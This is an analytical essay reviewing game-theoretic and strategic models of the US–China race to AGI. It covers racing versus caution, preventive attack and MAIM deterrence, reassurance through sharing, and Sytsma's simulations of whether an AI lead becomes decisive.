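A leader can discourage a laggard from gambling by rewarding it for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares part of its technology with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous part, much as nuclear powers offer civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo the bomb. Money would be less reliable, because a leader that got far enough ahead could stop paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement. When being first is very valuable, such a deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Anthropic's proposal to cut Chinese laboratories off from American models and chips would leave the United States with less to offer in such a deal.

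### When mutual caution is stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organisation RAND model the race as a single choice by each of two countries, which can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

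A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, and it pays c. Accelerating is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff when c is below 16 and when c is above 16.

| What the two countries do | c = 10 | c = 30 |
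|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival keeps to the normal pace (66 instead of 60) or accelerates (50 instead of 34). Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although both would get 60 at the normal pace, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country does better at the normal pace if its rival also keeps to it, but it still does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates (30 instead of 14). Mutual caution and a race are therefore both stable.

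These payoffs also determine how much trust a country needs in its rival. With c at 30, keeping to the normal pace gains it 14 if the rival does the same and loses it 16 if the rival accelerates. It should therefore keep to the normal pace only if it thinks the rival is at least 53% likely to do so too. This threshold is 16/c, so a worse catastrophe makes caution easier partly because each side needs less trust in the other. If c were 160, a 10% chance would be enough.

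However high c is, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate prefers to accelerate too. This follows from the strong assumption that one accelerating country creates all of the danger and a second adds none. Suppose instead that c were 30 if one country accelerated and 50 if both did. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 14 by holding back and 10 by accelerating, and mutual caution would be the only stable outcome. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a change of this kind would alter the game.

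In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If one country accelerates, a rival can punish it by accelerating in every later round. Mutual caution is easier to sustain if it yields high returns before AGI arrives, if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and if being first is not too valuable.

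If the ordinary returns are the same whatever the countries do, a country that cheats gets a one-round head start, worth 16 if AGI arrives in that round, but starts a permanent race that leaves it worse off by c. When c is 10, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is more than 10/16, or 62.5%. So two countries that would race if they could choose only once may hold back for years while AGI still seems distant.

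Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round. If that chance rises as the technology improves, an agreement may fail when it is most needed, and a country that foresees this may break the agreement earlier. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

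### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

In the RAND game, caution is stable if a catastrophe would be bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model of countries already deciding whether to deploy AGI. Suppose AGI is worth V to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π, and a disaster causes each country a loss of D. A country that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −(1 − π)D.

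The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether the country or its rival deploys, so the country deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, it deploys if V is above 12.5, but it expects a net gain only if V is above 37.5. If V is 20, it expects to lose 14 by deploying and 20 by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 62.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

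The algebra is correct, but it assumes that if one country waits, the other will immediately deploy a system that is just as unsafe. The first country then faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it waits, so D cancels. If waiting might lead the rival to wait as well, D no longer cancels, because both countries could use the time to make their systems safer. Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research. The argument therefore fits the last days of a race between two sides that no longer expect each other to wait much better than it fits the years before.

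A country that believes its rival's AI would be less safe has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, deploying first is worth an extra 0.2 × D, or 20 in this example. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Since deployment costs 10, the country would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. If it has judged its rival correctly, going first reduces the danger. But both countries may think they are the safer one, in which case a greater fear of disaster makes them both hurry more.

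Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize with the loser. With the numbers above and D at 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets 40% of AGI's value. This is another way generosity toward a rival could make a race safer, if the rival believed the offer.

### When the leader pauses

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues asked when a state would pause its work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each of two states either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control lowers each state's payoff by C, which can be greater than 1. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused, but pausing makes a state less likely to win.

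They identified four possible situations, which they call worlds:

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the RAND game with c at 30.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas show how a lead can move two states from one world to another. The table assumes that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that small leads matter a good deal.

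| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

When C is 2, a leader that pauses while its rival races lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%. But it also lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, and it considers the trade worthwhile. The laggard prefers to race. Racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and it has little to lose because it would probably have been beaten anyway.

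So a lead can make the leader more cautious and the laggard less so. If C is between 3.6 and 8.9, the lead helps, because two states that would otherwise have needed to trust each other to pause now pause even without trust. If C is between 1.6 and 3.6, the lead does harm, because it makes a mutual pause unstable. The laggard's behaviour again depends on how bad losing would be. If the winner leaves the laggard 30% of the value of winning (W = 0.7), the laggard stops racing once C reaches about 2.2 instead of 3.6.

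"Pause" is a misleading word for the leader's choice in Roussel and colleagues' model, which is closer to careful development. A state that had stopped work would not beat a racing rival 62% of the time. A leader would find an actual moratorium harder to accept because it would give up more of its lead.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), prompted by Amodei's call that September to slow down, models something closer to a true pause. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, anywhere from full speed to a complete stop. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than AI development at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

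Only the most capable AI poses a danger, so the leader can reduce the danger without the laggard's help, while a pause by the laggard would not reduce it. The leader slows to the pace of safety research only if it expects to do better that way than by racing on. If it does slow down, the laggard catches up and both firms then keep to that pace.

Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20%, that a year of its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Three outcomes are then possible:

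- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms race. Racing together adds about 5 percentage points a year to the growth of their profits, which is more than the danger costs them.
- If the risk is between 5% and 10% a year, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable. Both firms would prefer the slower pace, but slowing down alone costs a firm 10 points of growth.
- If the risk is above 10% a year, keeping pace with safety is stable and constant racing is not. Even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while.

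Faster safety research makes caution more attractive because it reduces how much a firm gives up by keeping pace with it. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%. In the middle range, the leader's decision depends on what it thinks the laggard will do after catching up. A wrong guess may do the leader little harm. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout.

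A leader whose AI is already far ahead of safety research doesn't stop at all. Waiting would mean giving up too much growth, and the AI it had already built would remain dangerous in the meantime. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan of building a lead and using it later to work on safety. He could answer, in line with Amodei's view of a pause in 2023, that safety research goes faster with stronger models to study.

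Fudenberg and Koh also considered AI companies that use new models internally before releasing them. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, it can secretly speed up and build a lead before they respond. When the risk is moderate, firms keep pace with safety only if the delay is short enough. More information makes this race safer because a firm has less reason to speed up when its rivals can see it doing so and respond. Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners.

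### Assumptions behind the results

Most of these models have two competitors. In the 2013 model, with e = 1 and μ = 2 as before, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 60% with no information, and to about 67% with either private or public information. A lead is also less useful when several rivals are close behind, because an agreement with one of them leaves the others free to race. For example, a US lead over China is of limited use to an American company whose nearest competitor is also American.

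The models of Armstrong and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues, Tan, and Roussel and colleagues all assume a finish line, after which the loser can't catch up. This assumption is why a small lead is so valuable in their models, and it comes close to assuming that the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage. However, Roussel and colleagues point out that a state that had lost might still build its own superintelligence, with the same risks. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and a firm that falls behind merely earns less, which makes it much easier for the leader to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but if being overtaken meant being conquered, a leader would need far more reassurance before it let anyone catch up.

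Every result also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. If most of the harm fell on whoever deployed the AI, D would no longer cancel in Tan's comparison, and a larger disaster would deter each country. Stafford and colleagues found that a frustrated laggard might gamble even then, but its rivals would no longer have a reason to deploy early to stop it. Competitors may also care about disasters to different degrees. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about them than democracies, and found that a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy.

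Finally, the models treat each country or company as one rational decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration is also trying to win the next election, which may favour choices that harm the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about the risks. If they disagree, the less worried country's choice determines what both do. For example, if one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first accelerates whatever its rival does, and the second, seeing this, accelerates too.

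The laggard in these models can race, wait or make a deal, but it can't attack the leader. A real government that expected to lose the race might consider an attack.

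## Why a rival might attack before the lead becomes decisive

A government losing a race for a decisive strategic advantage may never again be as strong relative to the leader as it is now. If it expects the leader to dominate it later, it may attack while it still can. Such a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. A leader that fears a preventive attack has to decide how fast to move, how much to hide and what to promise its rival.

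### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Patell and Guest cite a 2006 paper by Robert Powell as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other.

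Suppose that in each of two periods, two states can either agree on how to divide a prize worth 1 or fight over it. If they fight, each side loses c and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. One state is in decline, so its probability of winning a war falls from p1 in the first period to p2 in the second.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2p1 − c. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, 1. In the second period, the rising state need only offer what the declining state could then get by fighting, p2 − c. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 − c, and the declining state attacks if

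2p1 − c > 1 + p2 − c, or p1 − p2 > 1 − p1.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from p1 = 0.7 today to p2 = 0.2 tomorrow. If war brings a loss of c, attacking today is worth 1.4 − c to the declining state. Peace today is worth at most 1.2 − c, which is the whole prize today plus the 0.2 − c it could expect from fighting tomorrow. The declining state therefore attacks even if its rival offers it everything today.

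If c is 0.1, a war now gives the declining state 1.3 and the rising state 0.5. Both would do better if the rising state gave up the whole prize now and 0.4 of it later, giving them 1.4 and 0.6. But in the second period the rising state could avoid war by offering only 0.1, and the declining state knows that the rising state would gain 0.3 by breaking its promise.

The cost of war, c, cancels in the comparison because it would be the same in a later war. It no longer cancels if c is so high that the declining state could not credibly threaten war later. In the example, the declining state still attacks if c is 0.3, but not if c is above 0.4. In a nuclear war c would presumably be far higher, which is a strong reason to doubt that a government would start one over AI.

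A longer future makes an attack more attractive. If there are nine later periods instead of one, and domination would leave the declining state with nothing in any of them, peace is worth at most 1 and war is worth 10p1 − c. Even if c is 1, attacking is better than peace if the chance of success is above 20%. A state that expects permanent domination may therefore attack even when it will probably lose. But Patell and Guest note that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary, in which case American restraint would only need to last until the adversaries caught up.

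### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this reasoning to argue against proposals for an American race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The advantage would be decisive only if the jump in capability were too fast for others to match and undermined nuclear deterrence. But a rival that believes all this must see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might risk a limited attack to stop the project, hoping that neither side would let the fighting become a nuclear war.

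Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the United States might be able to race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The project might be secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the United States could lose. This last possibility is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a two-year lead that allowed the United States to be careful would also take away its rivals' hope of winning.

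The argument is less complete than it looks, because it takes less conviction to join a race than to attack a nuclear power. A government that thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of being decisive might spend hundreds of billions of dollars to get it first, but might not risk losing its cities to stop someone else from getting it. States could therefore spend a long time convinced enough to race but not to fight. The danger of war would then grow as AI improved and their doubts disappeared.

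Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, like the countries in Abraham and colleagues' game when a catastrophe is severe enough. They believe inspections could provide the necessary trust, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and because inspections would expose industrial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's view fits today's industry better, since the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public.

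### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat of attack might prevent a race instead of causing a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states already live under a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to monopolize superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and puts everyone at risk if it loses control. On this account, rivals will disable the project before it is finished, by covert sabotage if possible and by open attack if necessary, so a state that understands this will not attempt a monopoly.

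In this account, the laggard's threat of force makes the leader cautious. No treaty is needed, but Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should help keep the standoff stable by making clear how they would respond to different provocations, putting data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. They also think governments should agree not to fortify their AI projects, following the precedent of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. The standoff is supposed to last only until states can verify what their rivals are doing and develop AI more safely.

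This deterrence works only if the rival expects subjugation, can see it coming, can stop it and accepts the risk of escalation. The leader must also prefer backing down to fighting. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that an outcome that depends on several steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

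### Would the threat work?

Delaney doubts that China would expect subjugation, mainly because even a superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, is more confident that deterrence would hold, and concludes that the fear of a rival's AGI does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single step would offer a chance of total domination. Mazarr also writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts see the competition as gradual too.

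In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states can live with most military disadvantages, but a state with the only superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. They think the most likely route to that position is the full automation of AI research. The rapid automation that Anthropic reported in 2026 makes this route harder to dismiss, but doesn't show that the result would defeat a nuclear power.

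Even if Fearon is right, a government might attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was about to become unstoppable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, emphasises that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do.

A rival might also believe that the leader could dominate it but would choose not to. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that makes victory possible with almost no resources or risk. A United States with only the first might decide that subduing China was not worth the resources or the remaining risk to American cities. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no state would stake its survival on the leader's restraint. They say that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

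The speed of progress affects whether a rival could see the danger in time. Delaney points out that very fast progress might take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never produce a decisive advantage. Deterrence is most likely to work if the critical period lasts months or years. Even then, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a rival could miss a real breakthrough or mistake routine work for one.

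A rival also has no obvious point at which to attack. A leader could expand its computing power and training runs gradually, so that no single increase seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. NATO has no exact rule for when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never do so. The point about deterrence is fair, but vague limits also make mistakes more likely. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

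Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large data centres are hard to defend against a rival's attack, and that building them underground could take three to five times as long. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. These arguments partly concern different aims, since delaying one leading project takes much less than crippling a whole industry. But a delay of six months may not be enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses an earlier proposal to enforce limits on AI by force, which assumed that outsiders could detect dangerous progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. A short delay would prevent it only if the attacker could keep delaying the project, or could use the time to catch up or make a deal.

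The risk of escalation is the biggest difficulty for the theory. Mueller notes that a small attack may be easy to deny but will probably do less damage. A large attack could do more, but the victim would know who was responsible and might retaliate with nuclear weapons. China's safest attacks may therefore be too weak to stop the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues think military strikes would probably be unnecessary, and Delaney adds that escalating gradually would show that China is serious while leaving time to negotiate.

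China also has alternatives to attacking. It might expect to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing American models. Mueller suggests that it could even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, if it expected to be better at using the technology.

Finally, the United States might not back down. Delaney thinks Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China could make a settlement easier by limiting its own AI too. But if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably retaliate. American leaders might also think China was bluffing, or refuse to look weak. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack, so the threat of sabotage may give states a reason to go faster.

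Mazarr also argues that MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first, but MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first. Delaney reports that Hendrycks and Khoja have answered that they meant the nuclear analogy loosely and that their argument doesn't depend on it. This defence of the logic is reasonable, but it means that decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would work.

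### When the leader is the attacker

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, analysed three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions. Patell and Guest put Burdette and colleagues at the low end of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

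In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables listed in the later version: the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

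The two-period example suggests why a monopolist might be the more likely attacker. For a laggard with a 40% chance of winning a war now and a 5% chance later, attacking would be worth only 0.8 even if war caused no losses (c = 0), while peace could be worth up to 1.05. The laggard has a lot to lose, but it is already too weak to gain from attacking. For a monopolist whose chance of winning is 90% today and will fall to 50% once its rival also has AGI, war is worth 1.8 − c and peace at most 1.5 − c, so it attacks if c is small enough.

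These numbers are invented, and RAND's conclusions also come from reasoning about scenarios. Still, they suggest that a leader with a temporary monopoly could both be safe from attack and have more reason than anyone else to start a war.

### Secrecy and speed

A leader that fears an attack has a reason to hide its progress, since a rival that doesn't know when the lead will become decisive can't time its response. But secrecy also prevents the leader from proving that it is holding back. A rival that discovers a hidden project is likely to assume the worst about the leader's motives.

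The leader also has a reason to hurry, because the sooner it has a decisive advantage, the less time its rivals have to act. Fear of attack is therefore bad for safety, since each month of testing leaves the leader vulnerable for another month. Sarah Kreps gives a different argument for speed in the collection. She believes the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the pace of the competition is the danger because racers cut corners.

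Speed may also provoke the attack the leader is trying to avoid. According to Clark, slower adoption of AI across the economy and armed forces lowers the risk, because states that are behind have time to catch up. A sudden change leaves them less time to do so and gives them more to fear. Hurrying therefore helps a leader most when its lead is almost decisive, and is more dangerous when its rivals still have time to react.

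### Reassurance and sharing

In the two-period example, a rival with a 70% chance of winning now has a reason to attack only if its later chance will be below 40%. The leader can therefore remove that reason and still stay ahead by sharing enough technology to keep the rival's later chance above 40%. But Mueller warns that sharing can make a rival better at attacking. He thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

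A promise of restraint would be credible in the example if the rising state would lose more by breaking it than the 0.3 it would gain. Patell and Guest call increasing this loss "tying hands", and a public pledge is the usual method. They doubt a pledge would be enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. An aggressive government could also make the same pledge and wait.

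Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. In Delaney's example, the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. Other countries would need to be sure that the AI worked this way, and the United States might not want to limit itself so severely.

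Partial reassurance may be enough, however. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one aggressively. Suppose a rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of the outcome it fears is then one in eight. If American promises lower the chance of aggressive use to 25%, the overall chance falls to one in sixteen, and a risky attack becomes harder to justify. Mueller also advises the leading country to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he expects this to be difficult because companies have a reason to make large claims to investors.

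A leader can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Mazarr would have the United States spread out and protect its AI facilities while offering a formal commitment not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortification because they want AI projects to stay vulnerable. Whether protection makes sense depends on whether the greater danger is an unnecessary war or a leader that races to superintelligence and loses control of it, since vulnerability to attack is one of the few things that might make such a leader stop. Protection also takes years to build, and a rival that saw the work begin might attack before it was finished.

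## Whether an AI lead would last and could overcome nuclear deterrence

The leader and the laggard both need to know whether a lead in AI would grow or shrink over time. The laggard has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up, and the leader has less reason to hurry if it expects to stay ahead. The leader also needs to know whether its AI could protect it from nuclear retaliation. Without that protection, it might become far richer than every other country and still be unable to conquer a nuclear power.

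### How a lead could feed on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would become lasting economic dominance. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which each gain helps the leader make further gains, so that the gap widens faster than the laggard can close it. The term covers only wealth, and Sytsma doesn't claim that a country this rich could force others to obey it.

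The model tracks three gaps between a leading economy and a lagging one: the quality of their AI (T), how widely they deploy it (D), and how much hardware they have to run it (H). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means that the two are level. Once the leader's initial head start fades, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

- Technology: λT + βD, where D counts only the AI that the hardware can run.
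- Deployment: ρT − δD, minus a penalty if D is larger than H.
- Hardware: μY − γH, where Y is the gap in income.

The most important number is λ, the yearly growth rate of the technology gap. If λ is negative, the laggard catches up through imitation and its own research. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves about every five years. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI by more than imitation helps the laggard, and the gap widens by itself.

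The other numbers measure slower feedbacks. A country learns from using its AI (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and extra income pays for more hardware (μ), but the laggard gradually closes the gaps in deployment (δ) and hardware (γ). Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every job. If investment also responds quickly, Y equals T + D, so a leader with twice the technology and twice the effective workforce has four times the income.

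A lead can grow even if λ is negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if β × ρ is larger than the product of the laggard's catch-up rates in technology and deployment. For example, if both catch-up rates are 0.2, their product is 0.04, so the gap grows when β and ρ are each 0.3 (a product of 0.09) and closes when they are each 0.1 (a product of 0.01).

A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, because a country learns nothing from AI that it can't run. But a richer country can build data centres faster. If it spends enough of its extra income on them, the shortage holds back the laggard for longer than the leader.

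### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two economies converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader reached at least 100 times the laggard's income within 20 years, which would require its income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the laggard's every year. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but had little effect on how often the economies converged.

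Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. In almost all the others, the gap came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware and took longer to develop.

Sytsma then tested what the laggard could do once the leader was five times richer. Denial would restrict the leader's computing hardware, slow its research and make its income harder to turn into new capacity. Containment would limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

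| Laggard's policy | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When AI progress reinforced itself, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it started earlier, so a laggard that fears this kind of progress has a reason to act before the gap is obvious. The right-hand column is less certain because it is based on only about 80 runs. The model also assumes the change in the leader's growth and doesn't represent how the laggard would cause it. A country with a fifth of its rival's income might control very little of what its rival needs.

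### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew the values uniformly from wide ranges because many of them have never been measured. The results therefore show what share of the chosen ranges leads to each outcome, and different ranges would give different shares.

λ was drawn from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws. A positive λ guarantees that the gap grows in this model, so most of the divergence follows directly from the choice of that range. The ranges for β and ρ, both 0 to 1, also favour the leader. If hardware is plentiful, their product is large enough for the gap to grow about 65% of the time, even with the fastest catch-up that Sytsma allows.

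The published counts show how much the first choice matters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did, which brings the overall share to 51%. If the chance of a positive λ were only 10% and the rest of the model stayed the same, the overall share would be about 13%.

The upper limit of 0.50 is rather speculative. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software improve about four times as fast, then assumes that half of this matters for the economy and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. If the leader kept a tenth instead, the limit would be about 0.2. The calculation also gives the leader a fixed growth advantage, which would widen T by the same amount each year, but the model multiplies this advantage by the existing gap, so the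 widening accelerates.

Chan and colleagues' evidence that AI could speed up its own development makes a positive λ more plausible but doesn't establish it. Both countries could go through an intelligence explosion, and λ depends on whether the leader gains more from its lead than the laggard gains by copying. Sytsma also points out that if laggards catch up faster when they are further behind, a gap that grows without limit in the model would instead stop growing at some very large size.

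If progress reinforces itself as the equations describe, a leader may be able to give up part of its lead to work on safety without losing its position, provided it knows how large the lead is. Sytsma doesn't discuss this implication. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the other feedbacks are negligible. A leader that gave up half of its technology gap would still reach any later gap, but about 2.3 years later. If it gave up the whole gap and its rival moved ahead, the feedback would start to help the rival.

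### How a lead might erode

Laggards can catch up in several ways, including espionage. In the less favourable of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up through distillation and loopholes in chip controls, and may overtake American ones. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. China would have the same reason to steal it if the United States got it first.

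A rival that stole the leader's model could catch up in technology overnight, but it would still need the chips to run the model. If it had a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run roughly a tenth as many copies, which would be a serious disadvantage if those copies were doing the research.

A laggard could also find allies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AGI doesn't bring a decisive strategic advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, because the other countries can resist the winner together and may catch up in time. Sytsma's model has only two competitors and leaves out new alliances, so we can't use it to estimate how much allies would help.

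The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a different reason to doubt that the first country to develop a technology will dominate. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, a process that took decades. Armed forces also have difficulty putting new technologies into widespread use. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy interviewed for OpenAI in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

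China may do better at deploying AI than at building the most advanced models. According to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate more on efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical machinery, partly because they are short of computing power and capital. The United States could therefore be ahead in technology but behind in deployment. Sytsma's simulations don't cover that case, because the leader starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware.

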